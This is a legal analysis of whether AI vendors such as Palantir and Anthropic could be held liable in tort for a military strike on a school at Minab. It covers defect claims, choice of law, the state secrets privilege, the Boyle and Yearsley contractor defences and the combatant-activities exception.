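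OpenAI is making a related argument in suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In a later motion, covered in Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. A targeting vendor such as Palantir is in a weaker position than OpenAI, which did not sell ChatGPT for shootings. Palantir sold Maven to help the military choose and strike targets, so an officer who approves a target on its screen is using the product as intended.

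The evidence that over-reliance was foreseeable is strong, and any vendor that follows its field would know of it. Shoker and Dorsey call over-reliance a well-documented risk. They report that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about one every four minutes, day and night, although many people shared the work. Years earlier, Dickinson observed in *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* that operators of automated defensive weapons often get only a brief chance to accept or reject the machine's choice.

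Dickinson also describes contractors whose analysis of drone footage is hard to separate from targeting decisions. In one reported case, a contractor watching live video essentially directed a Navy SEAL to a target. If a vendor's employees had helped analysts interpret Maven's output, the officer's approval would give the vendor less protection.

The vendor's argument is much stronger if the officer knew about the specific danger and went ahead anyway. An officer who saw that a record was ten years old, understood what that meant and struck without checking made a different kind of decision from one whose screen showed no sign of a problem. Cohen's sources suggest that something like the first case happened at Minab, though they do not establish what the approving officer saw.

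A jury can divide fault among several parties. In *Webb*, the jury assigned 49% of the fault to the asbestos manufacturer, 18% to the supplier and the rest to others. In some states, a jury can assign a share to the military even though the plaintiffs cannot sue it, and the vendor then pays only its own share of some or all of the damages. If a jury found the military 90% responsible for Minab, the families might win against Palantir but collect very little.

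### The sophisticated user and the component supplier

Vendors can also answer the failure-to-warn claim by arguing that the military already knew of the danger. Under California's *sophisticated-user* rule, a company need not warn trained users about dangers they know or should know about. The Supreme Court of California cites the example of a manufacturer that did not have to warn a certified air-conditioning technician about a common refrigerant.

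The Pentagon certainly knows that AI makes mistakes, and a general warning to that effect would probably add nothing. It may not know that a particular model tends to drop handwritten notes from long files. If the developer found this in testing and kept quiet, the rule should not protect it. The rule also does not answer a claim that the design itself was bad. (What the vendor told the government matters again for one of the federal defences.)

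Anthropic could also argue that it relied on Palantir to pass on warnings. California allows this defense if the supplier gave adequate warnings to the buyer, or sold to a sufficiently knowledgeable one, and reasonably relied on that buyer to warn others. But a jury usually decides whether the reliance was reasonable. In *Webb*, the buyer was the largest and oldest maker of asbestos products in the country and had known about the health hazards since the 1930s. The court still upheld the jury's finding that the supplier should have warned.

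The *component-supplier* rule does more to separate the developer's liability from the integrator's. It comes from section 5 of the Restatement, which The Florida Bar reproduces and which the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted as Tennessee law in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001). A component maker is liable if the component is itself defective and the defect causes the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the larger product, the integration made that product defective, and that defect caused the harm. Otherwise, the company that assembled the product is responsible for it.

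Under this rule, Anthropic would be liable for defects in Claude, and Palantir for defects in Maven. Anthropic would be liable for Maven's design only if its staff had substantially participated in it, and how much work that requires is uncertain. In *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), a federal judge in Florida held that designing car seats with the carmaker was not enough. But in *Garcia*, the court let a claim proceed against Google as a component supplier because it had allegedly contributed AI technology and specialised computing to Character.AI. Goldman worries that this reasoning could make any company that supplies a language model strictly liable for what others build with it. That seems to go further than the ruling, which relied on allegations of an unusually close relationship, but a court might also consider a partnership to put Claude on classified networks close.

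The rule is different under maritime law, where a manufacturer whose product requires a dangerous part may have to warn about that part even if another company makes it. Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn* (2021) discusses the Supreme Court case on this rule, *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), which involved companies that sold pumps and turbines to the Navy without the asbestos parts the equipment needed to work. If a court applied maritime law to missiles launched from ships, and if Maven needed a language model to work as intended, Palantir might have to warn users about Claude's known weaknesses as well as those of its own product.

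### Applying the rules to the four faults

The families' strongest claim would be against Palantir, for integration error. Suppose Maven received a warning that the record was years out of date and did not show it to the approving officer. The defect would be in Palantir's own product, Palantir could have displayed the warning at little cost, and the officer could not have knowingly accepted a danger that was hidden from him or her. The claim is much weaker if the Pentagon chose that screen layout or never sent the warning to Maven.

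If a model made the error, its developer is the natural defendant because the defect would be in its component. The families could also sue Palantir, since the seller of a finished product is generally liable for defective parts in it. They would have difficulty showing that an error amounts to a defect. All language models make some mistakes, and a jury might decide that a model that omits a relevant sentence once in ten thousand summaries is still better than a tired analyst. If the error came from a computer-vision model that the NGA produced, there might be no private developer to sue.

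Shoker and Dorsey write that language models helped identify and prioritise targets in Iran. Their claim goes further than CSIS's or Albergotti's, but they do not identify the models' output in any particular strike. If they are right, a model error could have led to deaths more directly than a bad summary would, but that would not prove that a model error occurred at Minab.

If officers approved targets without checking them, the families could bring a design claim against Palantir, arguing that the software made this too easy. The claim is plausible, but legal cause would be hard to prove because the officer's own carelessness also contributed to the harm. The families would have a stronger case if they could show that officers approved planted errors during testing and Palantir left the display unchanged.

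The families' weakest claim is the one based on stale data, though *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) gives it some support. In that case, a cargo plane crashed in Alaska while its crew was using a chart published by Jeppesen, a private company. The chart was based on a defective approach procedure that the government had designed, but an appeals court still upheld Jeppesen's liability because it had sold the chart as its own product. The families could argue that Palantir likewise turned a bad government record into a dangerous display. Palantir would respond that the Pentagon was both the source of the data and the customer, so it was more able than Palantir to know that the record was old. That distinction would probably defeat the claim unless Palantir had promised to check the data.

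### Which country's law applies

All this assumes that an American state's tort law applies, which is uncertain when the deaths happened in Iran. A federal court hearing a state-law claim must use the choice-of-law rules of the state where it sits, and the Supreme Court has refused to make an exception for weapons. *Day & Zimmermann v. Challoner* (1975) arose from a howitzer round that exploded too early in Cambodia, killing one American soldier and injuring another. The lower courts applied Texas product law to the manufacturer because they thought Cambodia had no interest in the dispute. The Supreme Court vacated that decision and sent the case back for the appeals court to identify and follow the choice-of-law rule that Texas courts would use, even if it led to Cambodian law.

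American states traditionally applied the law of the place of injury, but many now use more flexible rules. In death cases, courts commonly start with the law of the place of injury and depart from it if another state has a closer connection to the dispute. California instead compares the interests of the places involved. Families suing Anthropic in California would argue that the state has an interest in making its companies design software carefully, and that Iran has no interest in protecting a Californian company from claims by Iranian parents. Anthropic could answer that a country normally has the strongest interest in injuries on its own territory. The families have a reasonable chance of getting California law applied, but this is not certain.

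If Iranian law applied, it would replace most of the American doctrines on defects and component suppliers, and it could change the damages. Iranian law commonly compensates a death with *diya*, a sum that the judiciary sets each year, whereas an American jury tries to measure the particular family's loss and can sometimes add punitive damages. The vendors themselves might therefore ask an American judge to apply Iranian law.

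The judge would decide what Iranian law requires, with help from expert witnesses, and could refuse to enforce a rule that badly offended the public policy of the state where the court sits. If neither side raised the issue, the court would normally apply local law. The filing deadline can also depend on which law applies. California generally allows two years for a wrongful-death claim, the same as the FTCA allows for filing with an agency.

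### Using a developer's own documents

The best evidence about what a developer knew may already be public. AI companies publish *system cards*, documents that describe a model's test results and known limitations. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* explains how both sides are using them in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit by the parents of a sixteen-year-old who killed himself after using ChatGPT extensively. The parents cite OpenAI's documentation to show that the company knew of the risk, while OpenAI cites the same documentation to show that it tested the model and installed safeguards.

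In a Minab case, the families' lawyers would look for a weakness that a developer recorded before 28 February 2026, such as a tendency to omit facts when summarising long files. They would then ask for the internal tests behind the published result and any record of what the company did about the weakness. Business Law Today warns companies that they invite a failure-to-warn claim if they document a risk but not their response to it. The same cards could also be evidence against Palantir, because a company that builds a model into its own product may have to account for the limitations the developer disclosed.

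Published documents can also help the vendor. A clear statement that the model sometimes omits facts is a warning, and a customer like the Pentagon ought to read it. The published test results may also not reflect the model the military used. Anthropic has made special versions of Claude for national-security customers, and Business Law Today notes that developers often generate results offline, without the other safeguards used in deployment. If nobody tested for targeting errors, the families would have to argue that the danger was knowable, and they could cite published research on over-reliance.

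American courts generally do not allow plaintiffs to use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the earlier design was defective. If Palantir added a large red label for old records in April 2026, the families could not use the label to prove fault, but they could use it for some other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if Palantir denied that.

### Getting the evidence into court

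To show what happened to the Minab target file, the families would need logs of which documents Claude read, what it wrote, what Maven displayed and how long the officer looked at it. System cards do not record these details, and the logs, if they exist, are on classified systems. Without the logs, the families might not get past the first motion to dismiss, because federal courts require a complaint to allege enough facts to make the claim plausible.

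Suing the developer may not produce the logs either. Amodei said he did not know what part Claude had played, and Anthropic cannot hand over records it has never had. The families could argue that selling a model for such work without any means of learning about serious errors was careless. They could also subpoena the Pentagon, but federal agencies have their own rules for deciding whether to release records and let employees testify, and judges often defer when an agency refuses.

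The political question doctrine, which ended the *El-Shifa* case, could end this one too, even if the evidence were available. The doctrine also covers questions that judges have no workable standards for answering. A court could probably judge how Palantir designed a screen, but Palantir would argue that the commander caused the deaths, and the court might then have to decide whether the commander acted reasonably.

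Appeals courts have disagreed about when the political question argument bars a suit against a contractor. In *Carmichael v. Kellogg Brown & Root* (2009), one court dismissed a suit over a contractor's truck that overturned in an Iraq convoy, because the Army had controlled the convoy's speed and route. In *Harris v. Kellogg Brown & Root* (2013), another court let a suit continue over a soldier electrocuted in a shower in Iraq. It said the outcome could depend on which state's law applied. If the contractor had to pay only for its own share of the fault, a jury would also have to measure the military's share, and so judge the decision to house soldiers in badly wired buildings. The families would therefore prefer a law that makes each wrongdoer liable for the full loss. They could also cite *Koohi*, in which the court rejected the political question argument over the Iranian airliner before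 dismissing the case on other grounds.

The *state secrets privilege* is probably the bigger risk. It lets the government keep evidence out of court if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The head of the department must claim the privilege personally, and a judge must decide whether the claim is justified. If it is, the plaintiff's need for the evidence cannot override it. The government can claim the privilege in a suit between private parties, so it could intervene in a case against Palantir without being a defendant.

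The state secrets privilege can leave a plaintiff unable to prove that a weapon was defective. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx, an automatic gun that uses radar to find and shoot down incoming missiles, never fired. In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics* (1991), a dead sailor's estate sued the gun's manufacturer and other companies. The Navy claimed the privilege over the design and performance of the ship's defences and over its rules of engagement. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit because the estate could not prove a defect without that information.

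The plaintiffs in *Bareford v. General Dynamics* (1992), who included injured sailors and relatives of the dead, tried to avoid this result by relying on unclassified material, but another appeals court dismissed their case too. To prove that the Phalanx had failed, they would have had to show what it was supposed to be able to do, and the court thought a trial on that subject carried too great a risk of revealing secrets. None of these plaintiffs got a ruling on whether the gun was defective.

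The Minab families would have more public information about the product in their case. CSIS has described Maven's screens in detail, and Anthropic publishes long accounts of Claude's weaknesses. This could be enough to show that a vendor was careless, but the families would still need the classified history of one target to prove causation. The state secrets privilege could also end the case if it prevented Palantir from presenting a valid defence contained in secret logs. An official release of the Pentagon's review would help with both problems, since the government cannot easily claim that facts it has published are still secret.

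## The vendor's defence that the government approved the product

If the families get past the secrecy problem and show that Maven or Claude had a defective design, the vendor can still argue that the Pentagon approved the design and that a state jury should not overrule the Pentagon. Lawyers call this the government contractor defence, or the *Boyle* defence, after a Marine who drowned in a helicopter.

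### The helicopter hatch

In April 1983, a Marine Corps helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, and blamed the escape hatch. It opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut, and other equipment obstructed the handle. A jury awarded the father $725,000, but an appeals court reversed the verdict.

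In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices created a protection for military contractors that no statute provided. They drew an analogy with the discretionary-function exception, which protects the government from suits over its policy choices. The majority thought that selecting a design for military equipment was such a choice, since it often means trading safety against combat effectiveness. If nobody could sue the Navy over the design of a helicopter's escape hatch, they reasoned, it made little sense to let a jury hold the manufacturer, Sikorsky, liable for the same decision, particularly as contractors would pass the cost on to the government.

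State law therefore cannot hold a contractor liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

1. the government approved a reasonably precise specification for it;
2. the product matched that specification; and
3. the contractor told the government about any dangers in its use that the contractor knew of and the government did not.

The approval and conformity conditions ensure that a government officer, and not just the contractor, considered the feature that caused the harm. The warning condition is meant to stop contractors from hiding risks. Without it, a contractor might lose the contract by disclosing a danger and would lose nothing by keeping quiet.

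The Court did not decide whether Sikorsky had met these conditions. It sent the case back because a jury must decide that question unless the evidence could support only one answer. A U.S. District Court in California, quoting an earlier case, summarised the defence as "the Government made me do it". The contractor has the burden of proving the defence.

The defence applies to claims by civilians as well as soldiers. The appeals court had based it on *Feres*, which covers only injuries to service members. The Supreme Court rejected that basis as too narrow because it would not block, for example, a civilian's suit over the noise of fighter jets. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that the defence would have covered children on the beach if the helicopter had landed on them. Nothing in the Court's opinion suggests a different result for children in Iran.

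Brennan also worried that a contractor could win with "a rubber stamp" from an officer who had never noticed the defect. Lower courts have partly addressed this concern by asking whether the government "meaningfully reviewed and approved" the specifications, according to vLex's *Bellwether Military Earplug Verdicts Underscore Importance Of Establishing The Government-Contractor Defense*.

The majority refused to limit the defence to contractors that had little part in the design. It reasoned that an official can make a real policy judgment about a design someone else drew up. This helps AI vendors, which do most of their own design work.

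### A stock helicopter and an air conditioner

The *Boyle* opinion gives an example of a purchase that the defence would not normally cover. A procurement officer orders stock helicopters by model number, and they happen to have hatches that open outwards. The government has no significant interest in that feature, so the manufacturer is in the same position as if it had sold to a private buyer.

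In the other example, the government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not how to build it. If state law requires a safety feature, the manufacturer can add the feature and still fulfil the contract. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on both examples in *Hencely*.

A commercial language model is much like the stock helicopter. Anthropic sells Claude to banks, hospitals and software companies, and the Pentagon did not choose the training methods that determine how often Claude omits a fact from a long file. Anthropic could reply that it made special versions for national-security customers. If officials asked for a version that refused fewer requests about classified documents, for instance, they chose that feature, and the defence might cover harm it caused. But the special version could also share the commercial version's tendency to omit facts, which no official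 chose.

Where the families sue could matter too. Law360's *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* (2026) explains that three federal appeals courts have applied *Boyle* to civilian contracts, while the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has generally limited it to military equipment. In 1992, the Ninth Circuit refused the defence to companies that had sold asbestos insulation to the Navy, because they sold the same insulation to other customers. Anthropic could be sued there because its headquarters are in San Francisco. These rulings are less of a threat to Palantir, because a system for choosing missile targets is clearly not an ordinary consumer product.

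### Whether a functional requirement is precise enough

AI contracts tend to describe what the system should do and leave the method to the vendor. In *The Dual-Use AI Boom*, Koesters and Lemons, two lawyers at Baker Donelson, identify this as a problem for the approval condition. A requirement to "summarise intelligence reports accurately" sets only a result, as a cooling capacity does for an air conditioner. A requirement to "show the date of the newest image on the approval screen, in red if it is more than a year old" specifies a design, and an officer who approved it must have thought about that screen.

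Litigation over firefighting foam shows how detailed a court may require a government specification to be. From 1969, the Navy had a military specification for foam for putting out fuel fires. Communities and individuals later sued 3M and other makers over chemicals in the foam that had contaminated drinking water. The specification called for "fluorocarbon surfactants". According to King & Spalding's *Focus on Forever* (2022), that class includes several hundred compounds besides the two at the centre of the litigation. A federal judge in South Carolina held that the specification was not reasonably precise. The judge also rejected the makers' argument that the government had genuinely taken part in designing the foam, according to Water Online (2022).

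If a specification that allows several hundred possible chemicals is too imprecise, a requirement to summarise documents is much less precise. A developer could try to narrow the requirement by pointing to the results of technical meetings, test plans and emails, since a specification need not be a single formal document. But those records would have to deal with the feature that caused the harm, so records about encryption would not help if the harm came from a sentence missing from a summary.

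The most useful precedent for vendors is *Getz v. Boeing*, which concerned equipment that depended on a computer. In February 2007, an engine on an Army Chinook helicopter suddenly shut down over Afghanistan, and the crash killed eight service members and injured fourteen. The Ninth Circuit's *Getz v. The Boeing Co* (2011) records that Army investigators suspected the digital unit controlling the engine's fuel, while a second investigation, conducted mostly by the manufacturers, attributed the shutdown to something else. Willamette Law Online's *Getz v. The Boeing Company* (2011) reports that the contractors satisfied all three conditions of the defence and won without a trial.

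Software does not rule out the defence. Engineers can specify in detail what an engine computer must do when a sensor gives a certain reading, but nobody can do the same for every document that an analyst might give to Claude.

Sometimes the government has not defined how it will measure a product's success. In *Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor*, Skubisz-Gonzalez discusses the Army's mixed-reality headset, a project worth up to $21.88 billion that Microsoft won in 2018. A Pentagon audit found that the programme depended on soldiers accepting the headset but had not defined a level of acceptance. Anduril, a defence technology company, took over the contract in 2025 and became responsible for the software that runs on Microsoft's hardware. If a headset failed in combat, each company could say that the government had approved the other's part, but both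 might lack a specification precise enough to prove it.

### Conformity when the output varies

A hatch conforms to its specification if it matches the drawing. But a language model can summarise a file correctly one day and leave out a school mentioned in the same file the next, so what counts as conformity for the model depends on what the contract promised.

If the contract promised accurate summaries without qualification, the false summary is evidence that the product did not conform, and the defence fails. A vendor is better off if the contract allowed a measured rate of error. If the Pentagon accepted one serious omission in every 1,000 summaries, and the model met that standard, an individual omission would be within the specification. The families would then have to challenge the standard itself, and *Boyle* would probably protect the vendor because an official weighed accuracy against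 speed in setting it.

That result could be harsh. If analysts had relied on one summary for each of the 1,000 or more targets on the first day of the Iran war, a fully conforming model would have produced about one seriously defective summary on average.

The conformity condition also requires evidence about the version that was in use. In *Getz*, the court accepted the government's certification, after careful scrutiny, as sufficient proof that the equipment conformed. The Ninth Circuit (2019) followed that approach in a case about an Osprey aircraft, and gave no weight to test data from a different version of a part. The families could use this reasoning against an AI vendor. If the Pentagon tested one version of a model in October and the vendor replaced it in January, the October results provide little evidence about the version the analyst was using in February. The vendor would need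 to show that the government approved the update, or at least a procedure for making updates.

### What the developer has to tell the government

Under *Boyle*, the supplier's duty is to warn the government, whereas the ordinary tort duty is to warn users. The *Boyle* duty also covers only dangers that the supplier actually knew about. In *Reducing Tort Liability Arising Out of Federal Munitions/Explosives Contracts*, Biagini, a lawyer who represents defence contractors, contrasts this with the usual standard, under which a company must also warn of dangers it should have known about.

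The actual-knowledge standard favours a developer that never tested for a danger. Shoker and Dorsey observed that the leading companies' safety tests do not cover military decision support. A developer that has never measured how often its model omits a protected site from a target summary has no omission rate to disclose. It would not lose the defence for concealment, though it might still lose it because nobody approved a precise specification.

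If a vendor has measured a problem, such as its model ignoring analysts' notes in 3% of long files, telling the Pentagon that "AI can make mistakes" should not be enough to support the defence. No court has yet decided how specific a warning about an AI model must be. The sensible reading of *Boyle* is that the vendor must disclose what an official would need in order to decide whether to buy the model, restrict its use or add a check. That would include the measured error rate, the conditions in which the error occurs and any sign that users fail to notice it.

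In the foam litigation, the judge found that 3M "knowingly withheld highly material information from the government" about its chemicals for decades (quoted in Reorg, 2022). An AI company's internal messages could be evidence of similar concealment if engineers discussed a failure that the sales team did not mention.

A published system card could serve as the warning, but a sentence deep in a long document is weaker evidence than a letter to the programme office. A warning from Anthropic to Palantir may also not be enough if Palantir did not tell the Pentagon, because *Boyle* refers to a supplier warning the United States. Anthropic would be much safer telling the government directly.

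Vendors also take a risk when they overstate accuracy. Koesters and Lemons note that claims about a model's hallucination rate, meaning how often it produces false information, could lead to a suit under the False Claims Act. That statute punishes companies that defraud the government and lets insiders sue on its behalf. Such a suit would not compensate the families, but it might uncover the test results they need.

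### If the Pentagon tested the product and kept using it

A vendor's best argument is that the Pentagon knew how well the product worked. Soldiers used Maven in repeated exercises before the Iran war. The Pentagon's figures showed that Maven recognised objects less accurately than human analysts did, and the military kept using it. Sive, Paget & Riesel's *PFAS Litigation Update* describes a *continued use* doctrine, under which the government can satisfy the approval condition by continuing to use a product with full knowledge of its defects, as long as the contractor disclosed what it knew. An appeals court used similar reasoning in 2008 to protect the makers of Agent Orange, the herbicide the military sprayed in Vietnam.

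Under this argument, even a standard product could count as an approved design. If the Navy had tested the stock helicopter, learned that its hatch would trap people under water and ordered 50 more, it would be hard to deny that someone in government had made a decision about the hatch.

Biagini recommends that vendors create the evidence for this defence in advance. The contract can identify the riskiest features, require officials to review them in detail, record that the product conforms before delivery, and list every known hazard and the government's response to it. A vendor with these records for Maven's approval screen would be well prepared for a trial.

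The strongest ruling against the vendors is *In re 3M Combat Arms Earplug Products Liability Litigation* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida. Former service members said that 3M's earplugs had failed to protect their hearing. An Army hearing specialist had told Aearo, a company that 3M later bought, that the Army would be interested in a plug with two different ends. Aearo designed one and sent 25 samples. The specialist complained that the plugs were too long for the Army's carrying case and stuck out too far to fit under a helmet, which he called "a show stopper". Aearo shortened them without sending him any drawings. He found the new samples acceptable, and the military began ordering the plugs in 1999.

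The judge held that none of this met the conditions in *Boyle*. The Army had never issued or approved a specification, and had no design contract with Aearo. Officials had tested samples, asked for a change and bought the product for years, which seems similar to how a government office adopts commercial software. 3M appealed, arguing that a purchase order was as good as a procurement contract, according to Lawsuit Information Center's *3M's Appeal of the First Earplug Bellwether Verdict*. In 2023, 3M agreed to pay about $6 billion to settle the litigation, before the appeals court had ruled on the point.

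The earplug ruling does not bind other courts, and the continued-use cases are in some tension with it. The difference may be what the government knew. The service members alleged that the earplug had a defect the Army did not understand when it accepted the samples. Similarly, officials could know that Maven misidentifies objects without knowing that it hides a warning about an old record. The vendor must show that officials knew about the danger that led to the deaths.

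The Pentagon's hurry may make this defence harder to prove. Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) describes a strategy issued seven weeks before the Minab strike, which emphasises rapid deployment and gives officials authority to remove barriers. A vendor could call that a policy decision to accept more risk, but a general decision to move fast does not show that anyone considered a particular screen or error rate. Faster purchasing also probably leaves less evidence of careful review.

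Based on the public record, Palantir could plausibly persuade a jury that the Pentagon approved some of Maven's design. Anthropic would find this harder, because the most likely defect in its product is a weakness that no official requested.

### How the defence applies to the four faults

If stale government data caused the strike, the vendor would seldom need *Boyle*, since the tort claim is already weak. The defence could still help if the families argued that Maven should not have relied on the old database. A contract that required Palantir to use the Defense Intelligence Agency's records would be a precise specification, and the government knew better than Palantir did that some of those records were old.

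Whether the defence covers a model error depends on who made the model and what the Pentagon knew about it. The developer of a commercial language model would probably fail the approval condition, unless the contract set an error rate or officials had learned of the specific weakness and continued anyway. Palantir has a much better defence for errors by the computer-vision models that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced. If the agency supplied a model and told Palantir to install it, the government chose that component.

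The details of the contract matter most when the fault is an integration error. In a hypothetical case, Maven receives the warning about the age of the school's record but displays it only after two extra clicks. If Pentagon officials had reviewed a mock-up and chosen the uncluttered screen, the two clicks would be a design the government approved, like the helicopter hatch. But if the contract merely required a screen for approving targets, Palantir could have displayed the warning and still fulfilled the contract, just as the maker of the air conditioner could have added the safety feature.

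The same analysis applies when officers rely on the product without checking its output. The military decides how long officers spend on each target and whether they must open the underlying documents. If it also specified approval with a single click, the vendor could defend that feature. The vendor's defence would be weak if its own designers had added the feature to make the product more pleasant to use. If the vendor's tests showed that officers approved planted errors, it would have to prove that it told the Pentagon.

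The families could frame some of these claims as a failure to warn the officers using Maven. Courts have adapted *Boyle* to such claims by asking whether the government itself decided what warnings users should see. The defence could therefore protect the vendor if the Pentagon decided to remove an accuracy notice from the screen, but it would not cover a manual that the vendor wrote alone.

### When the military orders a safeguard removed

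*Boyle* would protect a vendor best in a case without these ordinary mistakes. Suppose Maven cannot place a building on a strike list until an analyst has opened a recent image of it. Before a campaign, a Pentagon official orders Palantir in writing to remove this hold because it takes too much time. Palantir replies that the hold has caught 40 misidentified buildings in testing, including six schools, and that removing it will probably lead to civilian deaths. The official repeats the order, Palantir removes the hold, and a missile hits a school.

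The order is precise, the product conforms to it and the government has received the warning. State law might require the safeguard, but Palantir could not have both kept it in place and obeyed the order, so Palantir should win. The families could not recover from the government either, because of the exceptions to the Federal Tort Claims Act, even though both Palantir and the government knew that children might die.

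Small changes in the facts could take the protection away. If Palantir mentioned the 40 buildings but not the six schools, a jury might find the warning incomplete. If the official had ordered a faster system and Palantir decided for itself to remove the hold, the company would have chosen the design. A clause allowing the Pentagon to use a model for any lawful purpose would not be enough either, because it would not require the company to remove any part of the product.

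### The *Yearsley* defence

A vendor that followed a direct order could also use an older defence, from *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). In the 1930s, a construction company built dikes in the Missouri River for the federal government, and the altered river washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable, because the government had validly authorised the work and the company had done only what the government told it to do.

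In *GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court restated that a contractor can be liable despite the defence if it went beyond its authority or if the government could not lawfully give it that authority. *Boyle* borrowed from *Yearsley* but deals with the design of equipment, while *Yearsley* deals with carrying out the government's instructions. A vendor that sells targeting software and also runs it for the military might plead both defences.

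*Yearsley* would not help Palantir much if the error was accidental. The Pentagon authorised Palantir to provide targeting software, but presumably did not direct it to hide warnings. The Supreme Court has also treated a contractor's negligence as outside what the government authorised. The defence is stronger where the military ordered the safeguard removed, or where a Palantir employee at a command centre followed an officer's instructions exactly.

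Even then, the families could argue that the authority was invalid, because an official may have had no power to waive the hold if a binding regulation required it. The families might also argue that the government cannot authorise an unlawful attack, but the vendor would answer that its contract was to provide software, which is lawful in itself.

### *GEO Group* and the end of the early appeal

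Before 2026, some courts called the *Yearsley* defence "derivative sovereign immunity", as if the government's immunity extended to the contractor. The label mattered because a defendant with true immunity has a right not to stand trial. If a judge rejects the immunity claim, the defendant can usually appeal at once, since an appeal after the trial would come too late to protect that right.

GEO Group, which runs a private immigration detention centre in Colorado, tried to use this defence. Alejandro Menocal and other detainees sued it over two work policies. Under one, detainees had to clean common areas without pay or face up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. Under the other, they earned $1 a day for jobs such as cooking and laundry. Atkinson (2026), in *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case*, puts the number of detainees in the two classes at about 60,000. GEO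 said that the immigration agency had directed the policies. The trial judge found that GEO had developed them itself and rejected the *Yearsley* defence. GEO appealed immediately.

On 25 February 2026, three days before the Minab strike, all nine justices agreed that GEO had to wait until after trial to appeal. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that *Yearsley* is a defence on the merits, because it protects a contractor only if the contractor acted lawfully. An immunity would protect the contractor even if it had broken the law. If a trial judge wrongly rejects a merits defence, an appeals court can reverse the verdict. Kagan added that sovereign immunity belongs to the government alone, so a contractor cannot acquire it through a contract. The federal government had supported the detainees on this point.

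Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but called the majority's reasoning "oversimplified". Government officials can appeal immediately when a judge denies them *qualified immunity*, which protects them from some lawsuits over rights violations, even though that immunity can also depend on whether they broke the law. Alito would instead have asked whether delay would endanger an important constitutional or public interest, and thought it would not in GEO's case.

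A contractor can still appeal early if the trial judge certifies an important and difficult legal question and the appeals court chooses to hear it. FBT Gibbons' *A Shield, Not an Escape Hatch* warns contractors that judges rarely allow this.

### What waiting costs a vendor

A vendor that cannot appeal immediately faces a more expensive defence, though its chance of eventually winning stays the same. Suppose a trial would cost the vendor $8 million, and an immediate appeal would cost $1 million and have a 60% chance of ending the case. With the appeal, the vendor expects to spend $1 million plus 40% of $8 million, or $4.2 million. Without it, the vendor expects to spend at least $8 million, so it would pay up to $3.8 million more to settle.

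Delay also used to help contractors. An immediate appeal typically put the case on hold, and GEO's took more than three years. Over that time witnesses forget, and plaintiffs who need money may settle for less. Law360 expects the ruling to strengthen plaintiffs' position in settlement talks and send more disputes into discovery, where each side must hand over evidence. An AI developer might fear discovery more than the legal bills, because it would have to produce internal test results and let the families' lawyers question its engineers.

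The ruling may have only a limited effect on a Minab case, however. A vendor can still ask the trial judge to end the case before trial, and the ruling matters only if the judge refuses. The state secrets privilege might end the case before the judge decides. In California, the ruling changed little, because the Ninth Circuit had already refused in 2022 to allow immediate appeals of this kind.

A contractor almost certainly cannot appeal immediately when a judge rejects the *Boyle* defence, though *GEO Group* did not directly decide this. Law360 notes that even before the ruling, courts did not generally treat *Boyle* as an immunity, and some, including the Fourth Circuit, had already refused immediate appeals. The defence depends on whether the product met government specifications, a question about the merits.

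A vendor could object that *Boyle* is different because it displaces state law whether or not the vendor behaved well. But the Supreme Court noted in *GEO Group* that some defences unrelated to the merits are also not immunities. A vendor might do better under Alito's test, by arguing that a trial about targeting would interfere with a war, but no other justice joined his opinion.

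## The vendor's defence that the harm arose from combat

A vendor that cannot show that the Pentagon approved a defect can argue instead that the victims died in a military strike and that state tort law does not apply to combat. In its broadest form, this defence does not depend on what the contract required or what the company disclosed, so it could protect an AI developer that fails every condition in *Boyle*.

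Vendors base this defence on the FTCA's combatant-activities exception. The exception protects only the government, but some courts have reasoned that allowing suits against contractors would defeat its purpose. The Supreme Court rejected the broadest version of this reasoning in April 2026, in *Hencely v. Fluor*. But that case concerned careless supervision of an employee, and the closest precedent for a targeting error involves a warship.

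### The Iranian airliner

In 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, the US Navy began protecting Kuwaiti oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and was soon fighting Iranian vessels. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* entered Iranian waters and fired on gunboats. Minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas airport, which served both airlines and the Iranian military. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a computerised air defence system. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

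Relatives sued the United States for operating the ship negligently. They also sued the companies that had built Aegis, alleging that design defects had contributed to the mistake. No decided case is much closer to a suit over Maven.

In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of both claims, for different reasons. The government had sovereign immunity under the combatant-activities exception. The judges thought Congress had good reasons for that exception. The threat of damages makes people cautious, which Congress would not want in a battle. War also harms many innocent people, so it would be odd to compensate only the few whose injuries came from American negligence. Finally, not many Americans would want to punish sailors for mistakes made while defending themselves.

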